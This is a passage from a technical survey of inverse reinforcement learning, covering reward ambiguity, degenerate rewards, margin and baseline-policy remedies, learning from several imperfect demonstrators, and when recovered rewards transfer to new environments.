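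Lazzati and Metelli prove a general version of this. If the expert visited every state and the new environment adds no constraints, maximising the centroid for an optimal or softmax expert always selects the actions that were best in the old environment. Averaging then gives the same result as copying the expert's favourite action in each state. Because the range of values is symmetric, a reward that makes $s_2$ valuable counts as much as one that makes it worthless, so the average loses all information about where the expert was trying to go. The soft-optimal centroid can lead to different actions, but for a poor reason. The expert's favourite action has a higher log-probability in states where the expert was more decisive, so a planner that maximises the centroid favours those states. Fu, Luo and Levine had already shown that this reward can fail in new environments.

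The worst-case rule makes the ambiguity in the swapped world clearer but is not much more useful. If the reward entries lie between −1 and 1, choosing "move" forever can lose 3, and going to $s_2$ and staying there can lose 3.33. The rule picks between these two plans at random, with probabilities of 53% and 47%, and its worst loss is 1.58. Without any demonstration, the smallest worst loss would be 2.22. The user can therefore at least see that the learner gained little information about this task from the demonstration. If the reward depended only on the state, the learner would go to $s_2$ under either rule and lose nothing under any feasible reward. In this world, a credible assumption about the reward would help the learner far more than a better decision rule.

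The worst-case rule can be too cautious, because a single extreme reward can determine its choice, however implausible that reward is. The rule can also be hard to compute. In a new environment, the loss includes the best achievable return, which is convex in the reward, and maximising a convex function can require checking a very large number of corners of the feasible set. Rob-ReL avoids this only because its loss compares two fixed policies. Planning with a mean reward, by contrast, is an ordinary planning problem.

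The average-case rule is only as good as its prior, and a neutral prior is hard to define. A prior that treats all policies alike in the expert's environment may not do so in another. Lazzati and Metelli construct a new environment with two policies where, for one setting of the bounds, the prior gives the first policy only about a 40% chance of being optimal. It is also unclear whether a prior should treat policies alike. In their earlier example, the uniform prior on rewards makes leaving $s_1$ more likely because $s_2$ offers more choices, which many observers would consider a good reason.

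Both rules need a limit on the size of rewards, because scaling up a reward that makes the expert optimal keeps it feasible and increases any loss. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which every policy has an infinite worst-case loss unless the user bounds the rewards. A uniform average over an unbounded set is also undefined. Scaling the bounds equally in every direction changes the reported loss but not the choice, while changing their shape can change both. Alice's worst-case error of 0.82 is meaningful only because the rewards in that experiment lie between 0 and 1.

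The reported loss also depends on the feedback being true. Treating a nearly optimal expert as exactly optimal shrinks the feasible set and can only lower the uninformativeness, although the real error may grow. Lazzati and Metelli accept a stricter expert model as long as it seems realistic. If no realistic model makes the worst-case loss small enough, they conclude that the data alone are not enough for the task.

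## Whether the guarantees exclude degenerate rewards

The zero reward does little harm if a user weighs every feasible reward before acting. Every policy has the same return under it, so in the expert's own environment it adds nothing to a worst-case loss and does not change how policies rank by average return. It becomes a problem when someone plans with a single reward from the set, because every theorem about the set still holds if that reward is zero.

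### Rewards under which every policy is optimal

The zero reward is easy to recognise, but it belongs to a larger family. Every policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when some function $V$ of the state satisfies

$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')\qquad\text{for every state and action.}$$

Suppose $r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')$ for some function $V$ of the state. Then every policy $\pi$ satisfies $V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')\big]$, which is the Bellman equation for the value of $\pi$. For $\gamma<1$ this equation has only one solution, so every policy has value $V(s)$ in state $s$, and all policies are optimal.

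Conversely, suppose every policy is optimal. For any state $s$ and action $a$, a policy that plays $a$ in $s$ has value $V^*$ everywhere, so $V^*(s)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V^*(s')$. Rearranging gives the formula with $V=V^*$.

The family is a linear subspace with one dimension per state. Different functions $V$ give different rewards, because if two gave the same reward, their difference $w$ would satisfy $w=\gamma Pw$. The largest absolute value of $w$ would then be at most $\gamma$ times itself, which forces $w=0$ because $\gamma<1$. In the formula for the feasible set, the subspace consists of the rewards whose penalties are all zero. If the expert is exactly optimal, no penalty has to be positive, so the feasible set contains the whole subspace, whatever the expert does.

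Rewards in this family need not look trivial. In the two-state world, $V=(0,2)$ gives 0 for staying in $s_1$, $-1$ for moving out of it, 1 for staying in $s_2$ and 2 for leaving it. From $s_1$, staying forever earns 0, and so does moving at once and then staying in $s_2$, since $-1+0.5\times2=0$. From $s_2$, staying forever earns 2, and so does leaving for good. Someone reading only the four rewards might still conclude that the agent enjoys $s_2$ and dislikes the trip there.

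In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove a related result for rewards on individual transitions, when the observer knows only which transitions are possible. A reward makes every policy optimal in all environments consistent with that knowledge if and only if adding it to any other reward never changes how policies rank. Potential shaping always has this property. If any two possible next states can be reached by different actions, no other kind of reward has it, so every degenerate reward of this kind is a shaped version of the zero reward.

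Their work also gives a test for degenerate rewards. Every reward splits in exactly one way into a shaping term and a remainder that is balanced, meaning that its values on the transitions out of each state add up to $\gamma$ times the sum of its values on the transitions in. For the true reward in the two-state world, the remainder is $-0.3$ for staying in $s_1$, $0.1$ for leaving it, $0.3$ for staying in $s_2$ and $-0.1$ for leaving it. For the reward built from $V=(0,2)$, the remainder is zero everywhere. Anyone who knows the transitions can run this test before planning.

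### How a correct method can return one

Degenerate rewards belong to the feasible set, so an accurate estimate of the set has to contain them, or a reward close to each of them. The compatibility score does not exclude them either, because it is zero for any reward that makes every policy optimal.

The same thing happens in the linear program that Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* to estimate the feasible set from recordings of the expert alone. The best achievable return is the smallest average of $V$ over starting states, among all $V$ that satisfy $V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')\ge r(s,a)$ for every state and action. So a reward fits if some such $V$ has an average equal to the expert's return. Because the recordings give only estimates of the transitions, they relax the program and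 accept a gap of up to $\epsilon_g$ between that average and the expert's return.

For every reward in the resulting set, the theorem bounds the expert's loss relative to other policies that the recordings cover well enough. The bound is of order $\sqrt{SA/N}$, where $N$ is the number of trajectories, plus $\epsilon_g$ and a term that vanishes as trajectories get longer. The zero reward is always in the set and satisfies the theorem trivially. Requiring a smaller gap $\epsilon_g$ strengthens the theorem but makes this degeneracy worse. The relaxation slightly penalizes any nonzero $V$, so if the data satisfy the relaxed constraints with slack, setting $\epsilon_g=0$ leaves only the zero reward.

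The guarantee establishes only that the expert does well under the recovered reward. A planner needs the converse, that any policy that does well under that reward behaves like the expert.

### Whether such rewards are too rare to matter

Defenders of the feasible set can reasonably reply that degenerate rewards are a negligible part of it. The feasible set of a deterministic expert has $SA$ dimensions and the degenerate family has $S$, so the family has zero volume in the set. Kim and colleagues proved a sharper result in 2026, that for rewards in the interior of the set, only the expert's behaviour (or, for an expert that randomises, the behaviours it mixes) is optimal. For a reward drawn at random from a deterministic expert's set, only the expert's behaviour would be optimal with probability one.

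Linear-program solvers, however, do not choose a feasible reward at random, and many return a corner of the feasible set. The 2026 paper requires rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, which rules out the zero reward but not a constant one. Under this constraint, the feasible set in the two-state world has six corners for an expert that starts in $s_1$, moves to $s_2$ and stays there. The last column gives the expert's return minus that of a policy that picks actions at random, with returns multiplied by $1-\gamma$.

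| Stay in $s_1$ | Move from $s_1$ | Stay in $s_2$ | Move from $s_2$ | Cost of staying in $s_1$ | Cost of leaving $s_2$ | Gap over random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 0 | 0 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

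Only the top corner makes the expert's behaviour uniquely optimal. Three others leave one of the two mistakes unpenalised, and the bottom two make every policy optimal. The fifth corner is the reward built from $V=(0,2)$, with 1 added and the result divided by 6. Kim and colleagues point out that the reward a solver returns depends on its objective and on how it breaks ties.

Estimation error weakens the reply further, because nearly degenerate rewards are common. With 100 states and 4 actions, a deterministic expert leaves 300 penalties free. If each is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, the chance that at least one falls below 0.01 is 95%. A small error in the estimated transitions is then enough to make some wrong action look better than the expert's.

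The reply fails if the expert makes mistakes. Suppose that, over 100 recordings, the expert stays in $s_1$ once and leaves $s_2$ once. An observer who assumes the expert is exactly optimal has to set both penalties to zero, because an optimal expert takes only optimal actions. The feasible set is then exactly the degenerate family.

### What a soft-optimal expert rules out

An observer who assumes a soft-optimal expert can account for the expert's occasional mistakes. Under any reward in the degenerate family, policies differ in value only by their entropy bonus, so a soft-optimal agent picks every action equally often. An expert that does anything else rules out the whole family. If the expert picks the better of two actions 62% of the time, about 70 visits to a state are enough to tell it from a random one at two standard errors. At 51%, the observer needs about 10,000 visits.

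*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) treats constant rewards and potential shaping as separate problems. Any strictly concave bonus solves the problem of constant rewards, because it leaves only one optimal policy for each reward. The entropy bonus also determines the reward up to shaping, but other bonuses can fail to do so, such as the sparse Tsallis entropy, under which the agent may give poor actions zero probability. Safety constraints on the expert can also prevent the reward from being determined up to shaping.

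A guarantee that excludes every degenerate reward can still allow the log-policy reward, $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$. This reward is not degenerate, because it separates the expert's behaviour from other behaviour in the expert's environment, but it only restates the policy and does not explain it.

### Asking for a margin

The oldest remedy keeps the exactly optimal expert and asks for more than consistency. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell look for the reward that best distinguishes the observed policy from others. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) set out the program, which for a state-only reward is

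$$\max_{|R(s)|\le R_{\max}}\;\sum_s\min_{a\ne\pi(s)}\Big[(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\Big](s)\;-\;c\,\|R\|_1 .$$

The sum adds up the lead of the expert's action over its closest rival in every state. The limit $R_{\max}$ prevents the solver from increasing the objective indefinitely by scaling up the reward, and the last term favours rewards that are zero in most states. In the two-state world, the lead is $R_2-R_1$ in both states. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $c<2$, the solution is $-1$ in $s_1$ and 1 in $s_2$, which is the true reward up to shift and scale. With $c>2$, the solution is zero everywhere, so too strong a preference for simple rewards brings back the degenerate reward that the margin was meant to exclude.

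The method assumes that the expert's mistakes would be about as bad as the limits allow. A driver who avoids both puddles and cliffs gives no evidence about which is worse, and the program tends to push the rewards for both to the lower limit.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) apply the margin to whole policies and require a wider margin over policies that differ more from the expert's. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the weakness is that if the expert is suboptimal, no reward makes it both optimal and clearly better than everything else observed. For example, if the expert moves from $s_1$ in one recording and stays there in the next, no reward can make each choice better than the other by a margin.

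Other theorists make the margin a condition on the problem. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls a problem $\beta$-strict separable if some reward, with absolute values adding up to 1, gives the expert's action a lead of at least $\beta$ in every state. On the order of $(S^2/\beta^2)\log(SA)$ samples are then enough to find a reward under which the expert is optimal for the true transitions. This number grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. With 100 states, 4 actions and $\beta=0.1$, it is about 6 million before constants. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives a lower bound on the samples needed for the same class of problems. In the experiments in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021), $\beta$ strongly affects how many samples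 the algorithm needs.

An observer rarely knows $\beta$ in advance, so the 2019 paper instead offers a check on the recovered reward, which can confirm with high probability that the expert is optimal under it. Requiring a margin is also a problem when estimating the whole set, because it can leave the estimated set empty.

### Using a policy known to be worse

Kim and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2024. The user adds recordings of a policy that is almost certainly bad, such as one that picks actions at random. The user then chooses the reward in the estimated set with the largest gap between the expert's return and the bad policy's. Every degenerate reward has a gap of zero, so the user never chooses one if the set contains a reward with a positive gap. In the table of corners, this rule selects the top row.

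Selecting that row removes the degeneracy but leaves other ambiguity in place. Under the selected reward, leaving $s_2$ is three times as bad as staying in $s_1$, while under the true reward the two mistakes are equally bad. The rule also assumes that the random policy is worse than the expert. If the two were equally good, the program would produce a false difference between them.

In simulations with 10 states and 2 actions, Kim and colleagues compared their linear programs with a maximum-likelihood method, using 200 runs for each sample size. The linear programs generally came closer to the optimal behaviour. Adding comparisons between pairs of trajectories improved their results further, and graded comparisons, which record how much better one trajectory is, helped more than yes-or-no ones.

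A grade can justify a strict constraint, such as that one trajectory's return must exceed another's by at least 0.1. This excludes the degenerate family if the trajectories start in the same state and chance plays no part. Otherwise a degenerate reward can satisfy it. For example, under the reward built from $V=(0,2)$, every trajectory from $s_2$ earns 2 more than every trajectory from $s_1$. With yes-or-no comparisons, when people contradict themselves, the reward that minimises the disagreement may make the two trajectories equal, so the 2024 method tolerates a set amount of error.

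The 2026 paper states the constraint for average returns, so it does not depend on chance. If demonstrator A is known to beat B by 0.1, and B to beat C by 0.2, every remaining reward must give the best policy an average return at least 0.3 higher than the worst, which no degenerate reward can do.

The same paper proposes a coverage penalty for cases where nobody knows such differences. It requires every state-action pair that no demonstrator visited to fall short of $V$ by at least a margin $\delta$. Any policy then loses at least $\delta$ times the share of its time that it spends on unvisited pairs, minus the smallest error bound declared for any demonstrator. If $\delta$ is no larger than that smallest bound, a constant reward still satisfies the constraints, because raising $V$ equally in every state creates the required margin and uses only $\delta$ of each demonstrator's error bound.

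| Remedy | What the user has to accept | When a degenerate reward survives |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | Mistakes cost about as much as the limits allow | The penalty on nonzero rewards is too heavy |
| Strict separation | Some reward gives the expert's action a lead of $\beta$ in every state | Never, but the condition may be false |
| Gap over a bad policy | The chosen policy really is worse | No reward in the set separates the two |
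| Known difference in average return | Someone knows its size under the true reward | Never, for a common starting distribution |
| Coverage penalty | What nobody tried is bad | The margin is within the declared error bounds |

### Several imperfect demonstrators

The 2026 method of Kim and colleagues is the most developed combination of these ideas. It does not require an optimal expert, and it keeps only the rewards under which each demonstrator $k$ is suboptimal by at most a declared amount $\epsilon^k$.

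A new demonstrator makes the set of rewards smaller exactly when some reward in the current set gives it a loss above its declared bound $\epsilon'$. A simpler sufficient condition is $\epsilon'<\alpha/Z$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the new demonstrator's time spent on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and $Z$ is the number of pairs visited so far. This is sufficient because the reward that assigns $1/Z$ to each visited pair and zero elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, so it is in the current set, and it gives the new demonstrator a loss of $\alpha/Z$. With 100 visited pairs and $\alpha=0.2$, the condition requires a bound below 0.002, which is less demanding than it looks because rewards sum to 1 over all pairs.

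Two theorems limit how wrong the remaining rewards can be, provided the declared bounds exclude none of the target rewards, which all make the true optimal policy optimal. Write $d^\star$ for that policy's occupancy measure. Under every reward in the set, its loss is at most

$$\min_{(d,\epsilon)}\big\{\|d-d^\star\|_1+\epsilon\big\},$$

where $d$ is any mixture of the demonstrators' occupancies and $\epsilon$ the same mixture of their bounds. A mixture inherits the averaged bound, and moving from the mixture to $d^\star$ changes the return by at most the distance between them, because no reward exceeds 1.

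The other theorem does not require any demonstrator to be near-optimal. Let $\tilde r$ be a bad reward, meaning one under which the optimal policy loses more than $\delta$. Suppose that, under some reward $r'$ for which the optimal policy is still optimal, a demonstrator's loss is within $\delta$ of its declared bound. Suppose also that changing $r'$ to $\tilde r$ benefits the optimal policy's return more than the demonstrator's. Then the demonstrator's loss under $\tilde r$ exceeds its bound, which excludes $\tilde r$. If there is such a demonstrator for every bad reward, only rewards with a loss of at most $\delta$ remain, which is how several people who each know a different part of a task can jointly reveal the whole. A finite number of demonstrators is enough if the condition also holds for rewards with a loss of exactly $\delta$.

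Neither theorem excludes a constant reward, under which no policy incurs any loss. Kim and colleagues therefore still need the gap over a bad baseline policy to select a reward.

The same paper also proves that two standard methods can keep a constant error in cases where its own bound is as close to zero as one likes. One is maximum entropy IRL with a separate noise level for each demonstrator, fixed in advance from the declared bounds. The example has two actions, one demonstrator that nearly always takes the right one, and several that always take the wrong one and have a declared bound of 1. The likelihood combines all the demonstrators, so the bad ones outweigh the good one. If all noise levels equal 1, two bad demonstrators are enough to make the estimate prefer the wrong action by at least 0.5. They don't affect the feasible set, because their bound rules out no reward.

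The other method learns from rankings. In the example, one demonstrator is optimal, two mostly take a second-best action, and one always takes the worst. The method uses only the comparisons that rank each of the first three above the last. Two of these favour the second-best action and one favours the best, so the method gives all the reward to the second-best action. If the rankings had also placed the optimal demonstrator above the two that mostly take the second-best action, the same likelihood would have given all the reward to the best action.

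Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts or detours, using 100 trajectories per demonstrator and 20 random maps. In one case the $k$-th demonstrator knows $k$ portals, and in the other each demonstrator knows one portal, different from the others'. The numbers are the average loss of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
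|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case matters more because no demonstrator in it is close to optimal and the maximum entropy method barely improves. But a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, so although the table shows that the recovered rewards hardly contradict the optimal policy, it does not show how well an agent trained on them would behave.

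Their experiment with a language model uses a better measure. The task is to answer an arithmetic question with a chain of one to five calls to five tools, such as add and multiply. Each of five demonstrators knows one tool and writes a placeholder wherever another is needed. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to score responses, and measured how often it scored the correct response above one with a single wrong tool name. They give a constant reward a score of 0.5 on this test. Over 10 runs, the feasible-set method's score rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five, and averaged 0.702. Maximum entropy averaged 0.323, which is below the score for a constant reward.

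For this experiment they learned advantages instead of rewards and values. Every degenerate reward has an advantage of zero for every action, so they all reduce to a single function, which the baseline objective scores at zero. The baseline response replaces every tool name with the placeholder, which is the same error the demonstrators make outside their specialty. The feasible-set method therefore learned from the baseline that the placeholder is bad, while the maximum entropy method did not have this information. The comparison cannot separate the benefit of intersecting the sets from the benefit of knowing one bad policy.

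## Whether ambiguity matters when the reward is reused in a new environment

A reward can separate the expert's behaviour from every alternative by a clear margin and still mislead an agent once the environment changes. In the swapped version of the two-state world, "stay" leads from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and "move" leaves the agent in $s_1$. An agent starts in $s_1$ and plans with one of three rewards that explained the original expert equally well: the true reward, the shaped reward from the first section, or the reward that a researcher gets by assuming that staying earns zero.

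| Reward used for planning | Value of going to $s_2$ and staying there | Value of never leaving $s_1$ | What the agent really earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Staying earns zero | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With the true reward, the agent goes to $s_2$. With either of the others, it chooses "move" forever and never leaves $s_1$.

The trouble is that a table of shaped rewards carries the old transitions with it. The table contains the term $\gamma P\Phi$, the discounted average potential of the next state, and $P$ describes the environment in which the expert acted. In a new environment with transitions $\tilde P$, harmless shaping would have to use $\tilde P$ instead. Adding and subtracting the right term gives

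$$r'=\underbrace{r+\gamma\tilde P\Phi-\Phi}_{\text{harmless in the new environment}}+\;\gamma\,(P-\tilde P)\Phi .$$

The last term acts as a false bonus. For the shaped reward, $\Phi=(1,2)$, so in $s_1$ the false bonus is $+0.5$ for "move" and $-0.5$ for "stay", a difference of 1 in favour of "move". Under the true reward, "stay" is better by only 0.5, so the shaped reward favours "move".

A user who knew $\Phi$ could recompute the bonus for the new transitions, and the agent would then go to $s_2$. But the observer knows only the total for each state and action, and the original ambiguity prevents them from splitting it into reward and bonus. The false bonus is smaller when the transitions change less. If the swap happened only some of the time, both wrong rewards would still make the agent choose "move", which is the right choice until the swap happens more than half the time.

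### Comparing what the data hide with what a use requires

Skalse and colleagues have a general way to decide when ambiguity is harmless. Treat the data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward into what the observer would see with unlimited data, and the intended use as a function $g$ that turns a reward into the result the user wants, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless exactly when

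$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2)\qquad\text{for all rewards }R_1,R_2.$$

In practice, this means listing the changes to the reward that the data cannot detect, and checking that none of them affects the result.

A reward that depends on the next state as well as on the state and action allows a further change, called redistribution. One can raise the reward for landing in one state and lower it for landing in another, as long as the average reward for the state-action pair stays the same. One can also set the rewards of impossible transitions to any value.

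| What the observer learns from unlimited data | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| A soft-optimal policy, or a softmax over optimal action values | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons between all possible pieces of trajectory | Changes to impossible transitions |
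| Error-free comparisons between the same pieces | Changes to impossible transitions, positive rescaling and, in some environments, other changes that preserve the order |

An optimal policy for the same environment stays optimal under every change in the second row. These include all the changes in the first and third rows, so the data in the first and third rows are good enough for planning where the expert acted. Error-free comparisons are not, because they reveal only the order of outcomes, and planning in a random environment also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Noisy comparisons reveal more because the frequency of mistakes measures that difference, which is also why a soft-optimal expert reveals more than a perfect one. This relies on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

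When a reward is reused in a new environment, the user wants a different result from it, and much less ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues consider any true reward, any old and new transitions, and any target number for each state-action pair whose transitions have changed. They prove that some reward differs from the true one only by redistribution in the old environment, yet its average reward in the new environment equals the target for every such pair.

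In the two-state world, moving from $s_1$ always led to $s_2$, so an observer can set the reward for moving and landing back in $s_1$ to 100 without contradicting any data. In the swapped world, moving from $s_1$ does land back in $s_1$, so that reward applies. The same argument works when the transitions are random. The data fix one average of the rewards for different next states, weighted by the transition probabilities, and the new environment uses different weights. Two different sets of probabilities are never multiples of each other, so the second average can still take any value after the first is fixed.

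If the reward depends only on the state and action, the ambiguity from redistribution disappears, but the ambiguity from shaping remains, and shaping still gave the wrong answer in two rows of the first table. A guarantee for a single environment therefore requires a stronger assumption about the reward.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

The best-known such assumption is that the reward depends on the state alone. In the two-state world it forces the reward in $s_2$ to be 1 higher than in $s_1$, and an agent with that reward goes to $s_2$ whatever the actions do. Fu, Luo and Levine built adversarial IRL on this idea in 2018, for environments too large for anyone to write down the transitions. Their method extends generative adversarial imitation learning by giving the discriminator a score with two learned parts,

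$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),\qquad D=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a|s)} .$$

The learner, whose policy is $\pi$, receives the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)=f-\log\pi(a|s)$, which is the score $f$ plus an entropy bonus. The discriminator and the learner train in turns. After training, the user discards $h$, which is meant to absorb the shaping, and reuses $g$.

Kang worked out in June 2026 that if the learner ends up matching the expert and the discriminator is flexible enough, $D$ is one half everywhere, so $f$ equals the expert's log-policy, $\log\pi_E(a|s)$. A cloned policy also provides this, so any advantage over cloning depends on whether $f$ splits in only one way into $g$ and $h$.

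In the two-state world with temperature 1, the equations give the correct difference between $g(s_1)$ and $g(s_2)$. The equations for $s_1$ are $g(s_1)-0.5\,h(s_1)=-0.974$ for staying and $g(s_1)+0.5\,h(s_2)-h(s_1)=-0.474$ for moving. Subtracting the first from the second gives $0.5\,(h(s_2)-h(s_1))=0.5$, so $h(s_2)-h(s_1)=1$. The equations for $s_2$ then give $g(s_2)-g(s_1)=1$.

Kang proves that this recovery works in general under four conditions: the true reward and $g$ depend only on the state, transitions are deterministic, any two states are connected by a chain in which each neighboring pair can be reached in one step from a common state, and training reaches the exact equilibrium. Kang also shows how it can fail when any one of these conditions is missing.

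If $g$ may depend on the action, $h=0$ and $g=\log\pi_E$ fit perfectly, but that reward keeps the agent in $s_1$ in the swapped environment. If the states split into groups with no links between them, $g$ can be wrong by a different constant in each group, as with the white and black squares a chess knight moves between. If training stops early, $f$ depends on how far the learner and discriminator have progressed against each other and gives little information about the expert.

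Random transitions cause a subtler failure. If moving from $s_1$ reached $s_2$ only 90% of the time and otherwise left the agent in $s_1$, the score would have to equal $\log\pi_E(\text{move}|s_1)$ after either outcome, which requires $h(s_1)=h(s_2)$. But then staying and moving would have the same score, although the expert chooses them with different probabilities, so no pair $g$, $h$ satisfies the equations. In 2024, Zhan, Wu and colleagues proposed replacing $h(s')$ with a learned model's estimate of its average. Kang points out that this removes the mismatch but does not by itself make the split unique, since the transitions must also meet a condition like the one Cao and colleagues gave for state-only rewards.

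Kang prefers an anchor action, which requires none of these conditions but does require the anchor's reward to be specified correctly. In the last row of the first table, the researcher assumed that staying earns zero and recovered a reward for every state and action, but that reward failed in the new environment because the assumption was false.

### Transfer without identification

Demonstrations from several environments can replace the assumption about the reward. With two soft-optimal experts, the rank condition described earlier makes the reward identifiable up to a constant, so it transfers to any environment. Rolland, Viano and colleagues show in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a weaker condition is enough if the reward only has to transfer to one particular environment.

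Let $U_i$ be the set of reward changes that amount to potential shaping in environment $i$, which means all functions of the form $w-\gamma_iP_iw$. Experts in environments 1 and 2 leave the changes in both $U_1$ and $U_2$ undetected. Such a change does no harm in environment 3 if it is also potential shaping there. So the reward transfers if and only if

$$U_1\cap U_2\subseteq U_3 .$$

Rolland and colleagues state the condition in terms of the ranks of two matrices, so a computer can check it from the transitions alone. The condition means that a third expert, acting in environment 3, would teach the observer nothing new about the reward. With a single expert, it becomes $U_1=U_3$ because the two sets have the same dimension. Most changes to the transitions violate this equality.

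The weaker condition matters because in some problems no number of experts can identify the reward. This happens whenever the state includes something that changes independently of the agent's actions, such as the weather or a market price. An agent that earns extra on sunny days behaves the same as one that doesn't, since neither can affect the weather. For the same reason, the ambiguity is harmless in any new environment where the agent still can't affect the weather.

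Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent one step in a random direction. With four experts acting under different wind patterns, adding another did not reduce the ambiguity further. The recovered reward was visibly different from the true one, but an agent that planned with it under a new wind pattern behaved optimally. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, with 400 states, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 required for identification. Observing the firm under two levels of random variation in productivity, 0.02 and 0.04, was still enough to predict its behaviour at 0.6.

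They also ask when a reward learned from two discount factors in one environment transfers to a third discount factor. A sufficient condition is that some action commutes with every other, meaning that taking the two in either order leads to the same distribution of states. The edges of a grid violate this condition, but the reward still transferred in their experiment.

### How different the environments have to be

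A rank condition either holds or fails, and it assumes that the observer knows every expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly the condition can mislead an observer with limited data.

Their example has two states, and the expert earns 1 in the second and nothing in the first. In the first environment, actions have no effect on where the agent goes. In the second environment, the only effect is that one action in one state changes the probability of the next state by a small amount $\beta$. The rank condition holds for every $\beta>0$. But the expert acts almost at random in both environments, so it is also nearly optimal for the true reward multiplied by $-1$.

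With $\beta=0.01$, the expert picks that action 49.8% of the time, and an expert with the negated reward would pick it 50.2% of the time. Telling the two apart at two standard errors takes about 50,000 visits. In a third environment, where an agent in the rewarded state can choose whether to stay, the expert would stay 66% of the time, while an agent that planned with the negated reward would stay 36% of the time.

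Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank with principal angles, which measure how far apart two subspaces are in direction. $U_1$ and $U_2$ always share the constant rewards, and the rank condition requires that they share nothing else. Apart from the zero angle due to the constants, the smallest principal angle measures how close the subspaces are to sharing another direction.

In the two-state world, this angle is 37 degrees if the second environment always swaps the actions in $s_1$, and 3.5 degrees if it swaps them one time in ten. Earlier, distinguishing the true reward from the log-policy reward took 16 visits in the first case and about 1,900 in the second, so the number of visits needed grew roughly as the inverse square of the angle.

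They prove two guarantees in these terms. If the observer has at least two experts whose environments differ enough, a reward that makes all of them nearly optimal transfers to any transitions, with a loss that shrinks as the required accuracy increases. If there is only one expert, the reward transfers to environments close to the original. They also give an algorithm that finds such a reward with high probability, in a number of steps proportional to $K^2/\hat\varepsilon^2$ for $K$ experts and a tolerance of $\hat\varepsilon$.

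The guarantee for one expert explains why the shaped reward worked in the two-state world while the swap was unlikely, but it does not cover the full swap. In a 2023 paper, the same researchers had proved that exact transfer to every environment in some neighbourhood requires the reward to be identifiable up to a constant. Users can therefore rely on Rolland and colleagues' weaker condition only if they know which environments the reward will be used in.

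### Carrying estimation error to the target

Even after a convention or a second expert has settled which reward to use, errors in estimating that reward carry over into the plan for the new environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues study how this happens in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They use expert demonstrations from a source environment, ordinary recordings without rewards from a target environment, and an affine normalisation of the kind described earlier, which fixes the average reward under a reference policy $\mu$.

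The obvious method is to estimate the reward first and then plan with it in the target environment. The estimate comes from a function $q$ that solves the source equation $q=u+\gamma P_\mu q$, where $u$ is the expert's log-policy minus the declared average reward and $P_\mu$ averages over next states and the reference policy's actions. A fitted $\hat q$ never solves this equation exactly, and the residual $b=u+\gamma P_\mu\hat q-\hat q$ leads to an error in the estimated reward. The two-stage method plans with that reward without correcting this error.

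That error is recoverable, because

$$(I-\gamma P_\mu)^{-1}\,b\;=\;q-\hat q .$$

The residual shows how far $\hat q$ is from the truth. Hao and colleagues solve the source and target equations as one problem and prove that, near the solution, this amounts to adding the correction automatically. The correction cancels the direct effect of an imperfect fit, but not errors in the estimated transitions, which enter the formula through $P_\mu$. They also caution that the joint problem is larger, so the coupled method may not do better on every finite dataset.

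They compared the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations, using different clinical dynamics in the source and target environments. With 2,500 expert episodes and 25,000 target episodes, the coupled method cut the mean squared error of the target's state values from 83.38 to 6.739, but the regret of the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. Both methods chose nearly the same treatments, and the two-stage method's error was mainly in estimating how good those treatments were. The improvement would therefore help a hospital a great deal in forecasting outcomes but very little in choosing treatments.

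Hao and colleagues state that they do not try to resolve the ambiguity. They select one reward with a normalisation, which here treats the reward of giving no treatment as known, and measure accuracy against that reward. If the assumed reward for no treatment is wrong, a more accurate estimate of the selected reward does not help.

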